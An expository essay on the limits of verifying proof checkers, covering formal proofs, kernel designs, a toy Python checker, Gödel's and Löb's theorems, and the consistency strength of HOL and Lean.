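# Can a Proof Checker Be Proved Correct? The Limits of Verifying the Verifier

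## What is a proof checker, and what would it mean for one to be correct?

A proof checker is a computer program that reads a proof written in a precise artificial language and checks whether every step obeys the rules of a fixed logic. Mathematicians use proof checkers on arguments too long or intricate for a referee, and engineers use them to show that software or a chip works as its designers intended. Some recent projects produce far more proofs than people could read. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty contributors settled 22,028,942 questions about which algebraic laws imply which others. Many of the contributors barely knew each other, and many of the proofs came from automated tools. The organizers relied on a proof checker called Lean, which checked proofs for about 600,000 of the questions, and ordinary scripts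 deduced the remaining answers from those.

Relying on a program in this way moves the doubt from the proof to the program. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison asked, "Who checks the checker?" The answer depends on what "correct checker" means, and people use the phrase for at least five different claims, which take some background to tell apart.

### Formal proofs

A *formal system*, or *logic*, consists of a language for writing statements, a set of starting statements (the axioms) and rules of inference for deriving new statements from old ones. The most familiar rule is modus ponens, which derives *q* from *p* and *p implies q*. A *formal proof* is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. In the 2008 survey *Formal Proof*, Harrison traces perhaps the first comprehensive system of this kind to the German logician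 Gottlob Frege in 1879. Frege's rules were precise, but they allowed the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which led to a contradiction now known as Russell's paradox.

In the early 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert proposed to put all of mathematics into a formal system and then prove that no derivation in it could end in a contradiction. To do that, he had to treat proofs themselves as objects of study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* explains that he took formulas and proofs to be sequences of signs, which a person can survey completely and manipulate without asking what they mean. *Incompleteness, Undecidability and Automated Proofs* (Calude and Thompson, 2016) restates the resulting demand in modern terms as Hilbert's criterion of mechanical testing, which requires rules so clear that a mechanical procedure can tell whether a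 purported proof obeys them. Such a procedure is possible because the legality of a proof depends only on the "shapes" of the strings in it, as the philosopher Sider notes in a handout on Hilbert.

In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn contrasted checking mathematics with checking a game of chess. A chess program can keep the board in memory and test each move against the current position. A mathematical checker has no equivalent of the board, because there are too many natural numbers for it to search them all when testing a claim about them. It can only compare each new line with the lines before it.

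Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. In first-order logic, the usual logic underneath set theory, a program can always decide whether a given list is a proof of a given statement. But as Harrison recounts, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists.

### The kernel

Full formal proofs are long and tedious to write, so people produce them with a *proof assistant*, a larger program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL Light. The user supplies the main ideas in a fairly readable language, and routines called tactics search libraries, simplify expressions and fill in missing steps. All of this takes a lot of code. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) reports J Moore's remark about the early prover NQTHM that, for a long time, anyone who wanted to believe everything it had checked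 would have done better to read all the proofs than to read the program, because the program was longer.

Designers therefore have a small part of the assistant, the *kernel*, decide whether a proof is valid. In Lean, as Bolan and colleagues describe it, the elaborator translates the user's text and the output of the tactics into a very simple core language, and the kernel checks only this translation. A faulty tactic or an AI tool that writes nonsense can waste users' time, but it cannot get an invalid proof past a correct kernel.

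Two designs keep the kernel small. The *LCF design* is named after a program by the computer scientist Robin Milner. According to Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, proofs easily filled the memory of Milner's first version, which ran at Stanford in 1972 on a machine that could address little more than one megabyte. In its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept the theorems but discarded the proof steps. To make that safe, he defined a data type, "theorem", whose values only the kernel can create. Each kernel function applies one rule of inference. For example, the modus ponens function takes the theorems *p* and *p implies q* and returns the theorem *q*. Other code may call these functions in any order, but the programming language's type checker prevents it from creating a theorem any other way. HOL Light follows this design, with ten basic rules and a kernel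 that Harrison put at about 400 lines.

Alternatively, the assistant can store every low-level step of the proof, so that anyone who doubts the verdict can check the file with a separate, simple program. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, say that a system satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if a small program can independently check its proofs. The proof may take up megabytes, but the program only has to check that each step follows one of a few rules. Lean and Rocq broadly follow this pattern, according to Peano Lab's course book *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*. A separate program that rechecks exported proofs is called an *external checker*.

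With either design, a skeptic must take something on trust. An LCF system produces no certificate, so the skeptic must trust its kernel and, as Pollack points out, the type system of the language that protects the kernel. Stored proofs can outgrow a computer's memory. To keep them short, many systems let the checker do calculations itself instead of reading them step by step, which Barendregt and Wiedijk concede is somewhat at odds with the requirement that the checker be simple. In practice, the two designs differ less than their advocates' tone suggests. Harrison observes that an LCF kernel checks a complete proof, one step at a time, and can easily be modified to write those steps out for someone else to check.

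The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work properly for a verdict to be right: the checker, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003) notes that with either design, people need to examine and trust only a small part of a large proving system. Both designs still depend on the layers beneath the checker, and a user can enlarge the trusted base without meaning to. For example, Lean's native_decide shortcut adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, so the Equational Theories Project banned it.

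### A checker in ten lines

The following Python program is a complete checker for a fragment of propositional logic, the logic of whole statements joined by words such as "implies".

```python
def imp(a, b): return ("->", a, b)

def check(proof):
    for n, (f, rule, x, y) in enumerate(proof):
        if rule == "K":    ok = f == imp(x, imp(y, x))
        elif rule == "E":  ok = f == imp("False", x)
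        elif rule == "MP": ok = (0 <= x < n and 0 <= y < n
                                 and proof[y][0] == imp(proof[x][0], f))
        else:              return "reject"
        if not ok:         return "reject"
    return "accept"
```

Each line of a proof holds a formula *f*, the name of a rule and two further entries. Rule K allows any formula of the form A → (B → A), since a statement that holds still holds under an extra assumption. Rule E allows False → A for any A, where False is a fixed statement that is never true. Rule MP, modus ponens, takes the numbers of two lines, *x* and *y*, and the program checks that both come earlier in the proof and that line *y* has the form "line *x* implies *f*". Full propositional logic needs more axioms, each of which would add a similar line to the program.

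Here is a valid proof in three steps, numbered from 0 as Python numbers them:

```
0   False -> p                             E
1   (False -> p) -> (q -> (False -> p))    K
2   q -> (False -> p)                      MP 0, 1
```

Line 0 has the shape E allows. Line 1 is an instance of K, with False → *p* for A and *q* for B. Line 2 cites lines 0 and 1, both earlier, and line 1 consists of line 0, an arrow and line 2, so the program returns "accept".

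Now delete the test `0 <= x < n and 0 <= y < n`, and consider this:

```
0   False -> False    E
1   False             MP 1, 0
```

Line 1 cites itself. Line 0 reads "line 1 implies line 1", so the one remaining comparison succeeds, and the damaged checker accepts a proof of False. De Bruijn remarked that setting a text out as a sequence of lines excludes circular reasoning. This holds only if something enforces the order, as the deleted test did.

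Once False has been proved, two more lines prove any formula A. Rule E gives False → A, and modus ponens applied to False and False → A gives A. The same steps prove the negation of A. Most logics in use have some version of rule E, so if a checker accepts even one proof of False, all its other verdicts are worthless. A programming error that lets a checker accept such a proof is called a *soundness bug*.

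The bug would be easy to miss. Valid proofs cite only earlier lines, so the damaged checker would still handle a thousand genuine theorems correctly. Even a programmer who remembered the test might write `x < n` where the program above has `0 <= x < n`. In Python the index −1 means "the last item", so the circular proof would get through again with −1 in place of 1. This kind of mistake supports Pollack's insistence that anyone who vouches for a checker by reading it must understand the programming language as well as the logic.

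### Five claims under one name

The narrowest claim, *implementation correctness*, is that the checker's code accepts only proofs that obey the rules of its logic. A checker that rejected every proof would satisfy this claim, so it is no measure of usefulness. Careful reading of the code, tests with deliberately bad proofs, and comparison with a checker written by somebody else all provide evidence about implementation correctness. But because the claim covers every possible input, testing can seldom settle it, as Harrison says of programs in general, whereas a mathematical proof about the code can.

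The proof that the toy checker is correct is short. Suppose that every line before line *n* follows from the axioms. If the program passes line *n*, then that line is either an instance of K or E or the result of applying modus ponens to two earlier lines, so it also follows from the axioms. Line 0 has no earlier lines to cite, so it must be an axiom, and by induction every line of an accepted proof follows from the axioms. This argument fails if a line may cite itself.

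Even a proof checker with no bugs will accept a proof of False if its logic allows one. A perfect implementation of Frege's rules would accept Russell's contradiction, because it follows from those rules. *Consistency*, the absence of any proof of False, is a property of the logic rather than the code, so evidence for it has to come from reasoning about the logic. For the toy logic, a truth table is enough. It shows that K and E are true whatever truth values the letters take, and that modus ponens leads only from truths to truths, so False cannot be proved. Consistency is harder to establish for logics strong enough for arithmetic, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent one cannot prove its own consistency. Part of the case for these logics is that they have been used for a long time without anyone finding a contradiction.

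A logic is *sound* if everything it proves is true under its intended meaning, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. If *p* stands for "7 is a prime number" and we add *p* → False to the toy logic as a new axiom, the logic is still consistent, because the truth-table argument works with *p* set to false, but it now proves that 7 is not prime. To find this error, someone has to judge whether the axioms are true of the things they are meant to describe, since neither inspecting the code nor searching for contradictions would reveal it. Soundness in this sense is a property of the logic, although, confusingly, a "soundness bug" is a fault in a program.

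A further claim is that the compiled program, running on a real machine, behaves as its source code specifies. Evidence for this comes from engineering and ultimately from physics. Pollack suggests compiling the same checker with different compilers and running it on different processors. He thinks it unlikely that a platform fault would cause a checker to accept a bad proof, and "incredible" that independent platforms would produce the same mistake. A bug in the checker's source code, though, would remain on every platform. Engineers can also prove properties of the compiler and of a hardware model, but whether a physical chip matches its model is an empirical question. De Bruijn saw no way to get an absolute guarantee, but he held that computers are better than people at this sort of checking "in every respect".

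The last claim is that a theorem means what readers take it to mean, which can be false even if the theorem passes a perfect checker. Pollack separates the question "Is it a theorem?", which a machine can answer, from "What theorem is it?", which a machine cannot answer because that requires comparing the formal statement with an informal idea in somebody's head. Sometimes the display causes the misunderstanding. For example, a printer that dropped brackets would show (*p* → *q*) → *r* and *p* → (*q* → *r*) as the same formula. More often, the problem is in the definitions. Paulson complains of computer security proofs that used dubious models that favored the desired result, and Trinity College Dublin's lecture notes *Formal vs informal proof* call the gap between formal statement and intended meaning a frequent source of error. As Bolan and colleagues say of Lean, only human review can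 check this claim, whether a person or an AI tool wrote the statement. Reviewers need to read only the theorem's statement, the definitions it depends on, and any assumptions left unproved, which is much less work than reading the proof.

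## Is there a theorem that forbids a prover from proving itself correct?

One short induction proved the toy checker correct. Yet *Formal Proof: Reconciling Correctness and Understanding* (Calude and Müller, 2009) states that "one cannot prove the correctness of the formal prover itself", and calls this "a well-known result in computability theory". The paper mentions this only in passing, as an example of why even a formal proof cannot guarantee 100% correctness. Most of the paper is about what it takes to understand a proof, and describes twenty symptoms of understanding and software that could support them. It does not name the theorem, and the only reference it gives for it is a whole textbook, S. Barry Cooper's *Computability Theory*.

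Two theorems could be the source of the remark. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logic with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that its own checker will never accept a proof of False. Neither theorem prevents anyone from proving that a particular checker follows the rules of its logic.

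### Undecidability

Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what a program computes, except those that all programs have or that none have. So no program can take the source code of an arbitrary proof checker and always report correctly whether that checker is sound.

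Calude and Thompson add that correctness is "more undecidable" than termination, citing Cooper's textbook, so this may well be the result that Calude and Müller meant. Correctness is harder to decide because anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but no finite number of runs can confirm that a program gives the right answer on every input, or reveal that it fails by running forever on one of them.

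But these theorems are about methods that must work for all programs. Calude and Thompson point out that a logical analysis of one program's behavior may still prove that it never halts. Their example comes from an Isabelle proof, by Xu, Zhang and Urban, that the halting problem is undecidable. Part of that proof shows that a tiny Turing machine called "dither" stops on a tape with two marks and runs forever on a tape with one. Isabelle can prove that it stops by running it. Running it on the tape with one mark would never end, so Xu, Zhang and Urban used induction on the number of steps. The machine moves off the mark, finds a blank, moves back and is where it started.

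Calude and Thompson show that undecidability does have a consequence for individual proofs. Suppose a logic could prove every true statement of the form "program P never halts on input v", and no false one. We could then solve the halting problem by running P on v while using a proof checker to test every possible string of symbols, one after another, for a proof that P never halts on v. Eventually either P would stop or a proof would turn up. Since the halting problem has no solution, any logic that proves only true statements of this form must leave some of the true ones unproved.

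This argument does not identify the program. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem leads to a specific one. For a logic T, consider:

```python
n = 0
while not is_proof_of_false(n):
    n = n + 1
```

The function `is_proof_of_false` converts the number *n* into a list of lines, runs T's checker on the list, and tests whether the last line is False. If T is inconsistent, the loop eventually finds a contradiction and stops. If T is consistent, the loop runs forever, but T cannot prove this.

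### Gödel's second theorem, step by step

Let T be a logic that has machine-checkable proofs and includes *Peano arithmetic*, the standard axioms for addition, multiplication and induction on the natural numbers. The logics of Lean, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light all meet both conditions. "T proves A" means "there is a proof of A in T".

Statements of arithmetic are about numbers, so Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number. Dowek (2023), in *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, uses a scheme that packs two numbers into one:

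a ; b = (a + b)(a + b + 1)/2 + a + 1

To code a formula as a number, we number the basic symbols, then pack the number of the main symbol together with the codes of its parts and a final 0. We write ; for the operation that packs two numbers into one. For example, let the arrow be 0, False be 1 and the letter *p* be 2. The formula False has the code 1 ; 0 = 3, and *p* has the code 2 ; 0 = 6. The code of False → *p* is 0 ; (3 ; (6 ; 0)) = 0 ; (3 ; 28) = 0 ; 500 = 125,251. Anyone can reverse the calculation to recover the formula. A proof is built out of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way.

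Checking a proof is now a calculation with numbers, so arithmetic can express it by a formula Proof(x, y), which holds exactly when x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y. Writing this formula out amounts to writing a program, which takes up many pages according to Paulson (2021), *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*. The *provability predicate* is the formula "there is an x such that Proof(x, y)". Logicians write □A for "there is a number x that codes a proof of A". The consistency statement Con(T) is "not □False", meaning that no number codes a proof of False.

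A *Σ1 statement* asserts that some number passes a mechanical test, meaning a test that always finishes. A *Π1 statement* asserts that every number passes such a test, as in "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". □A is Σ1, since it asserts that some number codes a proof of A. Con(T) is Π1, since it asserts that every number fails to code a proof of False. The logician Dana Scott (2015) made the same point on a mailing list, in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems (Ken Kubota)*, noting that simple calculations capture the rules of deduction, while provability needs an extra "exists" and consistency an extra "all".

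T proves every true Σ1 statement, because when a number passes the test, T can reproduce the calculation that shows it. T can also refute every false Π1 statement by producing a number that fails. True Π1 statements are harder to prove, because testing numbers one at a time never ends. A proof has to give a general reason why they all pass, and T's axioms may not provide one.

Gödel's argument needs three facts about provability, which de Jongh (2006), in *The Incompleteness Theorems, their content and their meaning*, calls the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb conditions. Many authors call them the *derivability conditions*:

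1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. T proves □A → □□A.

Condition 1 holds because □A is a true Σ1 statement whenever T proves A. Condition 2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding a line of modus ponens gives a proof of B, and T can show that this works for any two such proofs. Condition 3 follows from carrying out the reasoning for condition 1 inside T. Writing all this out is laborious. De Jongh recounts that Gödel announced a full proof but never wrote it, and that everyone believed the theorem without one. Paulson began his formalization after a logician suggested to him that nobody had ever proved the second incompleteness theorem rigorously. It was the first machine-checked proof of that theorem, and it covers both the first and second theorems in under 12,400 lines.

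Next we need a sentence G that is equivalent to the statement that T does not prove G. Let E(w) be the formula "putting the number w into formula number w gives a sentence that T does not prove". Let *e* be the code number of E, and let G be E(*e*). By the definition of E, G is true exactly when T does not prove the sentence that results from putting *e* into formula number *e*. Formula number *e* is E, so that sentence is G. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves that G is equivalent to "not □G".

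From here the proof is short. T proves each of these lines:

1. G → (□G → False), from the equivalence just given.
2. □G → (□□G → □False), by applying condition 1 to line 1 and then using condition 2 twice.
3. □G → □□G, by condition 3.
4. □G → □False, from lines 2 and 3.

Now suppose T proves Con(T), which is "not □False". Then, by line 4, T proves "not □G". That is equivalent to G, so T proves G, and by condition 1 it also proves □G. T has proved both □G and its negation, so it is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T).

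The argument uses only the three conditions on T and the sentence G, so it applies no matter how T's checker is programmed. In *Distilling the requirements of Gödel's incompleteness theorems with a proof assistant*, Popescu and Traytel (2021) used Isabelle to work out conditions under which the theorems hold for a logic they specified only in part.

### Löb's theorem

People who believe a statement P because a checker accepted a proof of it in a theory T rely on the principle □P → P, "if T proves P, then P". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove this principle only for statements P that T already proves, where the principle is useless.

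Dowek obtains this by a small change to the previous proof. In place of G, use a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P. The same construction produces it, with a different formula in the role of E. T then proves:

1. L → (□L → P), from the equivalence.
2. □L → (□□L → □P), by conditions 1 and 2.
3. □L → □P, by condition 3.

Suppose T also proves □P → P. Together with line 3, this gives □L → P, which is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and by condition 1 it proves □L. Since T proves both □L and □L → P, it proves P.

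If P is the statement False, then □P → P is equivalent to "not □False", or Con(T), and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's result that a logic that proves Con(T) also proves False. Löb's theorem is more general because it also applies to statements unrelated to consistency. For an unsolved conjecture about primes, for example, T cannot prove that any proof of the conjecture in T would be right unless it also proves the conjecture itself. The same obstacle arises when a reasoning system has to decide whether to trust a successor with the same logic.

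### What a logic can prove about its own checker

The toy checker could be extended to all of Peano arithmetic (T) by adding one test for each further axiom and rule. The program would be longer but would work the same way.

If this checker accepts a particular file as a proof of A, then "the checker accepts this file" is a true Σ1 statement, and T proves it. T also proves A, since the file contains a proof of A. If T is consistent, then for each number *n*, T proves that *n* is not the code of a proof of False, but T does not prove the single statement that no number is the code of such a proof. De Jongh calls the step from infinitely many separate facts to the general statement an "infinite jump", which no formal system can include among its rules.

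T can still prove some general statements about the checker. The most useful is implementation correctness, meaning that every proof the checker accepts obeys the rules of T. The induction that established this for the toy checker also works here. It requires coding lists as numbers, expressing the program's loop as a calculation, and using induction on the line number, and Peano arithmetic can do all three. Each new rule adds one case, in which we show that if the test for the rule succeeds, the line follows by that rule. We don't need to know whether the rules are consistent.

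Dowek's proof of condition 2 is an example of such reasoning. He defines a small checking program that starts with a complete proof. If the last step is legal, the program replaces the proof with the shorter proofs of the premises, joined by "and". If the step is illegal, it replaces the proof with 0. An axiom becomes 1. The program repeats this until a single 0 or 1 is left. Dowek then shows, by induction on the number of steps, that if the program accepts a proof of A → B and a proof of A, it also accepts the proof of B that combines them. He observes that Peano arithmetic can express the whole argument. Gödel's theorem therefore depends on T's ability to prove general facts about its own checker. The second theorem exists only because a theory can express its own consistency, although Dowek notes that many commentators take incompleteness to mean that a theory cannot express statements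 about itself.

Researchers have also done this for Isabelle, a real prover. Isabelle rests on a *metalogic*, a basic logic in which users define other logics. In *Isabelle's Metalogic*, Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021) formalized the metalogic in Isabelle/HOL, wrote a checker for its proofs, and proved in Isabelle/HOL that the checker is correct with respect to the metalogic. Isabelle/HOL is itself one of the logics that run on this metalogic.

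T proves that its checker accepts exactly the proofs that obey the rules. T therefore also proves that "the checker never accepts a proof of False" is equivalent to Con(T). If T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T), so it does not prove this claim either. Implementation correctness and the claim about False are both Π1 statements, so their logical form does not explain why T proves one and not the other. Implementation correctness concerns only whether the program matches the rules, while the claim about False depends on everything the rules can derive.

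Limiting the size of the proofs removes the obstacle in principle. The statement "No file smaller than one gigabyte is a proof of False" covers only finitely many files, so if it is true, T can prove it with a proof that checks each file. But nobody could carry out that proof, because there are about 2 to the power of eight billion files to check.

A programmer can also evade the theorem by adding a line to the checker that rejects any proof ending in False. T will easily prove that the altered program never accepts False. This gives no assurance that T is consistent, because if T were inconsistent, the program would still accept both a proof of *p* and a proof of *p* → False. Gödel's argument does not apply to the altered program because condition 2 fails. T cannot prove that whenever the program accepts the two premises of modus ponens, it also accepts the conclusion.

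De Jongh describes a subtler test devised by the logician J. Barkley Rosser, in which a proof of A counts only if no smaller number codes a proof of "not A". If T is consistent, this extra test never rejects a proof, so a checker that includes it accepts the same proofs as an ordinary one. T proves that Rosser's checker never accepts a proof of False, but cannot prove this of the ordinary checker. T also cannot prove that the two checkers always agree, because Con(T) would follow.

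In the other direction, even implementation correctness can be beyond a logic's reach if the program is perverse enough. Suppose that somebody adds this rule to the original toy checker:

```python
elif rule == "Z": ok = f == "False" and is_zf_contradiction(x)
```

Here `is_zf_contradiction` tests whether the number *x* encodes a proof of False in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory. If ZF is consistent, no number passes the test, rule Z never applies, and the program is a correct checker for the toy logic. If ZF is inconsistent, the program accepts a proof of False. The program's correctness is therefore equivalent to the consistency of ZF, so ZF can prove the program correct only if ZF is inconsistent. Calude and Thompson's argument guarantees that programs of this kind exist. Someone would have to write this one deliberately, though, and the tests in an ordinary kernel correspond to rules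 of the kernel's own logic.

### Why a self-issued certificate would be bad news

Suppose T's ordinary checker accepts a proof, written in T, that the checker never accepts False. If the proof obeys T's rules, Gödel's theorem implies that T is inconsistent. If it does not, the checker has a soundness bug.

An inconsistent logic T can prove its own consistency, Con(T), because every statement follows from a contradiction. A damaged checker can also accept a "proof" of its own correctness. Without its line-order test, the toy checker accepted a two-line proof of False. If we extended that damaged checker to arithmetic, two more lines would give such a "proof".

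De Jongh points out that T can prove a version of this warning itself, namely that if T's consistency is provable in T, then T is inconsistent. He concludes more broadly that a consistency proof cannot normally increase our confidence in a system, because the proof has to use methods that the system does not contain. He still credits Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proofs for Peano arithmetic with deep insights. Whether a proof exists in a stronger logic is a separate question from how much reassurance it can give.

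### Two attitudes to the limit

Harrison ran into this limit when he set out to verify HOL Light. He wrote that "regardless of implementation details", anyone who wants to prove the consistency of a proof checker needs a logic that in some respects goes beyond the checker's own. He cited both Gödel's theorem and one by the logician Alfred Tarski, which concerns truth instead of provability. If T had a formula True(x) that held for exactly the codes of true sentences, the construction that produced G would produce a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction. So the claim that everything T's checker accepts is true cannot even be written as a single sentence of T.

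Harrison ran into both theorems because he wanted to compare the code with what the logic means, by interpreting its formulas in a universe of sets. Such a comparison also proves the logic consistent. Comparing the code with a list of rules, as Nipkow and Roßkopf later did for Isabelle, avoids this problem. But Harrison had good reason to want more, because even an abstract statement of HOL's rules includes intricate definitions, such as how to substitute one expression for another without confusing their variables. A mistake in these definitions would become part of the specification, and a checker that copied it would count as correct. Harrison thought the meaning of the formulas was simpler than the rules, and so a better standard to check the rules against.

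In practice, he worried about more mundane errors. He reports that almost all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives had involved renaming variables. A careless substitution can turn "for every x there is a number different from x" into "there is a y different from y". Gödel's theorems don't prevent a logic from proving that its checker avoids this mistake.

In *Do Gödel's incompleteness theorems matter?*, Paulson (2021) bluntly dismisses most remarks about the consequences of incompleteness and argues that the theorems are no obstacle to formalizing mathematics. He accepts that the second theorem destroyed Hilbert's hope of proving strong systems consistent in weaker ones. But if mathematicians need an axiom that implies the consistency of the system they have been using, they can add it to their proof assistant, since they would hardly have been using the system if they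 had thought it inconsistent.

Paulson was writing about mathematics in general, not about verifying a checker's code, and his argument doesn't contradict Harrison's statement. Harrison's first result is much in line with Paulson's advice, since it proves HOL consistent with the help of one additional axiom about sets. The two differ more in emphasis. Harrison's caution is relevant to someone who claims that a checker can never accept False, while Paulson's impatience is the better response to someone who cites Gödel as a reason not to verify checkers at all, because the theorem doesn't affect the part of the job where programmers make their mistakes.

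### Were Calude and Müller right?

Their sentence is true only if "correctness" includes never accepting a proof of False and the proof of correctness is in the prover's own logic. The theorem behind it is then Gödel's. Calling that theorem a result in computability theory is defensible, because Calude and Thompson derive incompleteness so directly from the halting problem, but undecidability alone would not support a claim about one particular prover.

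If correctness has the narrower meaning, that the code follows the rules, then the sentence is false, and Nipkow and Roßkopf's checker is a counterexample. It is also false if the proof may use a stronger logic, as Harrison's did. Calude himself later took a more relaxed view of such limits. He and Thompson wrote in 2016 that proof assistants had considerably diminished the value of incompleteness and undecidability as arguments against automating mathematics.

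In a footnote, Calude and Müller give a better reason for doubting that formal proof provides complete certainty. Makarius Wenzel, who designed Isabelle's proof language Isar, told Müller he was "certain" that the combination of hardware, operating system, compiler and Isabelle implementation was "not fully trustable". Gödel's theorem is irrelevant to that doubt, because the theorem would apply equally to a flawless checker on a flawless computer.

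## What is a consistency proof worth if it needs a stronger logic?

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that any consistency proof for Lean's logic must use something outside that logic. A skeptic can then ask why anyone should trust the stronger logic, and a consistency proof for that one needs something stronger still.

### The regress of logics

Start with Peano arithmetic, PA. Anyone who accepts its axioms as true should also accept that they do not lead to a contradiction, and so can add Con(PA) as a new axiom. Gödel's theorem applies to the enlarged theory as well, so we can repeat the step:

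PA₀ = PA, PA₁ = PA₀ + Con(PA₀), PA₂ = PA₁ + Con(PA₁), and so on.

Merging all these theories does not end the regress. Let PA_ω have the axioms of every PAₙ. PA_ω proves each of the statements Con(PA₀), Con(PA₁) and so on, but it does not prove the single statement that all of them hold. That statement would imply Con(PA_ω), because a proof in PA_ω is finite and so uses only the axioms of some PAₙ. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, reports that M. Vardi asked him in 2021 what was wrong with using the separate axioms Con(PAₙ) to argue, inside PA_ω, that PA_ω is consistent. Since PA_ω does not prove Con(PA_ω), we have to add that as an axiom too, and continue with theories numbered ω+1, ω+2 and beyond.

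Alan Turing studied such sequences in the 1930s and proved that, for every true Π1 statement, some version of theory number ω+1 proves it. There are many versions because a consistency statement has to contain a description of the theory's axioms, and the same axioms can be described in many ways. In a simplified example, let P be a Π1 statement, and describe a theory as "the axioms of PA, plus False if some number fails P's test". If P is true, this describes PA exactly. But the consistency statement written with this description implies P, because a failing number would make False an axiom. Nobody could know that the description fits PA without already knowing P, so the theorem does not offer a way around incompleteness. Turing recognized this problem. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) quotes his verdict that the theorem "as usual is of no value".

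In 1962 Solomon Feferman got further by adding, at each step, a stronger principle called uniform reflection: for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds. His sequences reach every true statement of arithmetic, not only the Π1 ones. Like Turing's, his proof depended on specially engineered descriptions of the axioms. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, regard the result as essentially negative, because it means the number of steps needed to reach a statement does not measure its strength.

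### Relative consistency

No logic sits at the top of the regress and proves all the others consistent, so logicians compare logics. A *relative consistency* proof shows that a logic T is consistent if another logic U is. The proof usually builds a model of T. Working in U, we choose a collection of objects and give each symbol of T a meaning in it. We then check that T's axioms hold there and that its rules lead only from truths to truths. By induction on the length of proofs, everything T proves holds in the model. False does not hold there, so T does not prove it. The truth table for the toy logic was such a model, with only two objects.

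If U can treat the whole model as one object and define truth in it, then U proves Con(T), something T cannot prove. If U can only translate T's statements one by one, the translation still turns any proof of False in T into a proof of False in U. Gödel used such a translation for the axiom of choice. He showed that choice and all the axioms of ZF hold in the constructible sets, which are part of the universe of sets. So ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice, is consistent if ZF is, and proving this takes no logic stronger than ZF.

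U also does not have to be stronger than T in every respect. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent from the assumption that a particular ordering, called ε₀, has no infinite descending sequence. As Walsh notes, almost everyone regards the other methods in the proof as finitary, so a skeptic about PA can concentrate on that assumption.

### Higher-order logic with and without infinity

*HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) measures how much extra strength one practical logic needs. Higher-order logic, on which Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light are based, has a type of individuals, a type of truth values, and types of functions built from these. The paper formalizes a core version of this logic as data inside Isabelle/HOL and investigates what the outer logic can prove about the inner copy. That depends on the axiom of infinity, the assumption that some function from individuals to individuals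 always gives different outputs for different inputs, yet never outputs at least one of the individuals. Adding 1 to a natural number is such a function, since the result is never 0.

Without the axiom, a model with a single individual is enough. It has two truth values, four functions from truth values to truth values, and sixteen functions from those four to truth values. Every type, however complicated, has finitely many members. Isabelle/HOL proves that the inner logic's rules preserve truth in this model, and hence that the inner logic is consistent. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because a logic that allows there to be only one individual cannot contain arithmetic. The proof does use infinity in the outer logic, if only because it covers infinitely many formulas.

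The axiom of infinity rules out every finite model, because it requires a function that never repeats a value but still misses one, and no function from a finite set to itself can do that. The obvious infinite model takes the natural numbers as individuals, then adds sets of numbers, sets of sets of numbers, and so on. Isabelle/HOL has a type for each of these levels, but this model needs a single type large enough to hold them all, and Isabelle/HOL cannot prove that one exists. Benzmüller and Kirchner argue that once the inner logic also has the axiom of choice, Gödel's theorem rules out every other construction in Isabelle/HOL as well. They therefore added Paulson's Isabelle/HOL axioms for a universe of sets and used them to prove the full logic consistent.

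That proof assumes less than the whole of set theory. It makes only seven assumptions about the universe of sets, the most important being that the subsets of any set also form a set. Every type in the model is a set that can be reached from the natural numbers by taking the set of all subsets finitely many times.

Plain Isabelle/HOL can prove the consistency of some theories that require infinitely many individuals. One example is the theory made up of the sentences "there are at least *n* individuals", one for each *n*. A proof of False could use only finitely many of these sentences, and a large enough finite model satisfies those. This argument fails for the axiom of infinity, which is a single sentence with no finite model.

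Harrison's 2006 proofs for HOL Light had already divided the problem this way. HOL Light itself was enough to prove its logic consistent without the axiom of infinity, but the proof for the full logic needed an extra axiom about a large universe.

### Lean and set theory

Lean's logic is a type theory with an endless series of *universes*, which are types whose members are themselves types. Measuring its strength requires *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes so large that the sets built up below one of them satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. ZFC cannot prove that any exist, because ZFC plus one inaccessible proves that ZFC is consistent. Each further inaccessible likewise lets the theory prove that the version with one fewer is consistent.

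*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) starts from two earlier constructions. In 1997 Benjamin Werner built models of set theory inside type theory, representing a set as a type A together with a function that assigns to each member of A a set, which is one of the represented set's elements. The more universes he used, the more inaccessible cardinals his model contained. In 2019 Mario Carneiro did the reverse, interpreting Lean's universes as sets bounded by inaccessible cardinals. Together the constructions show that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is.

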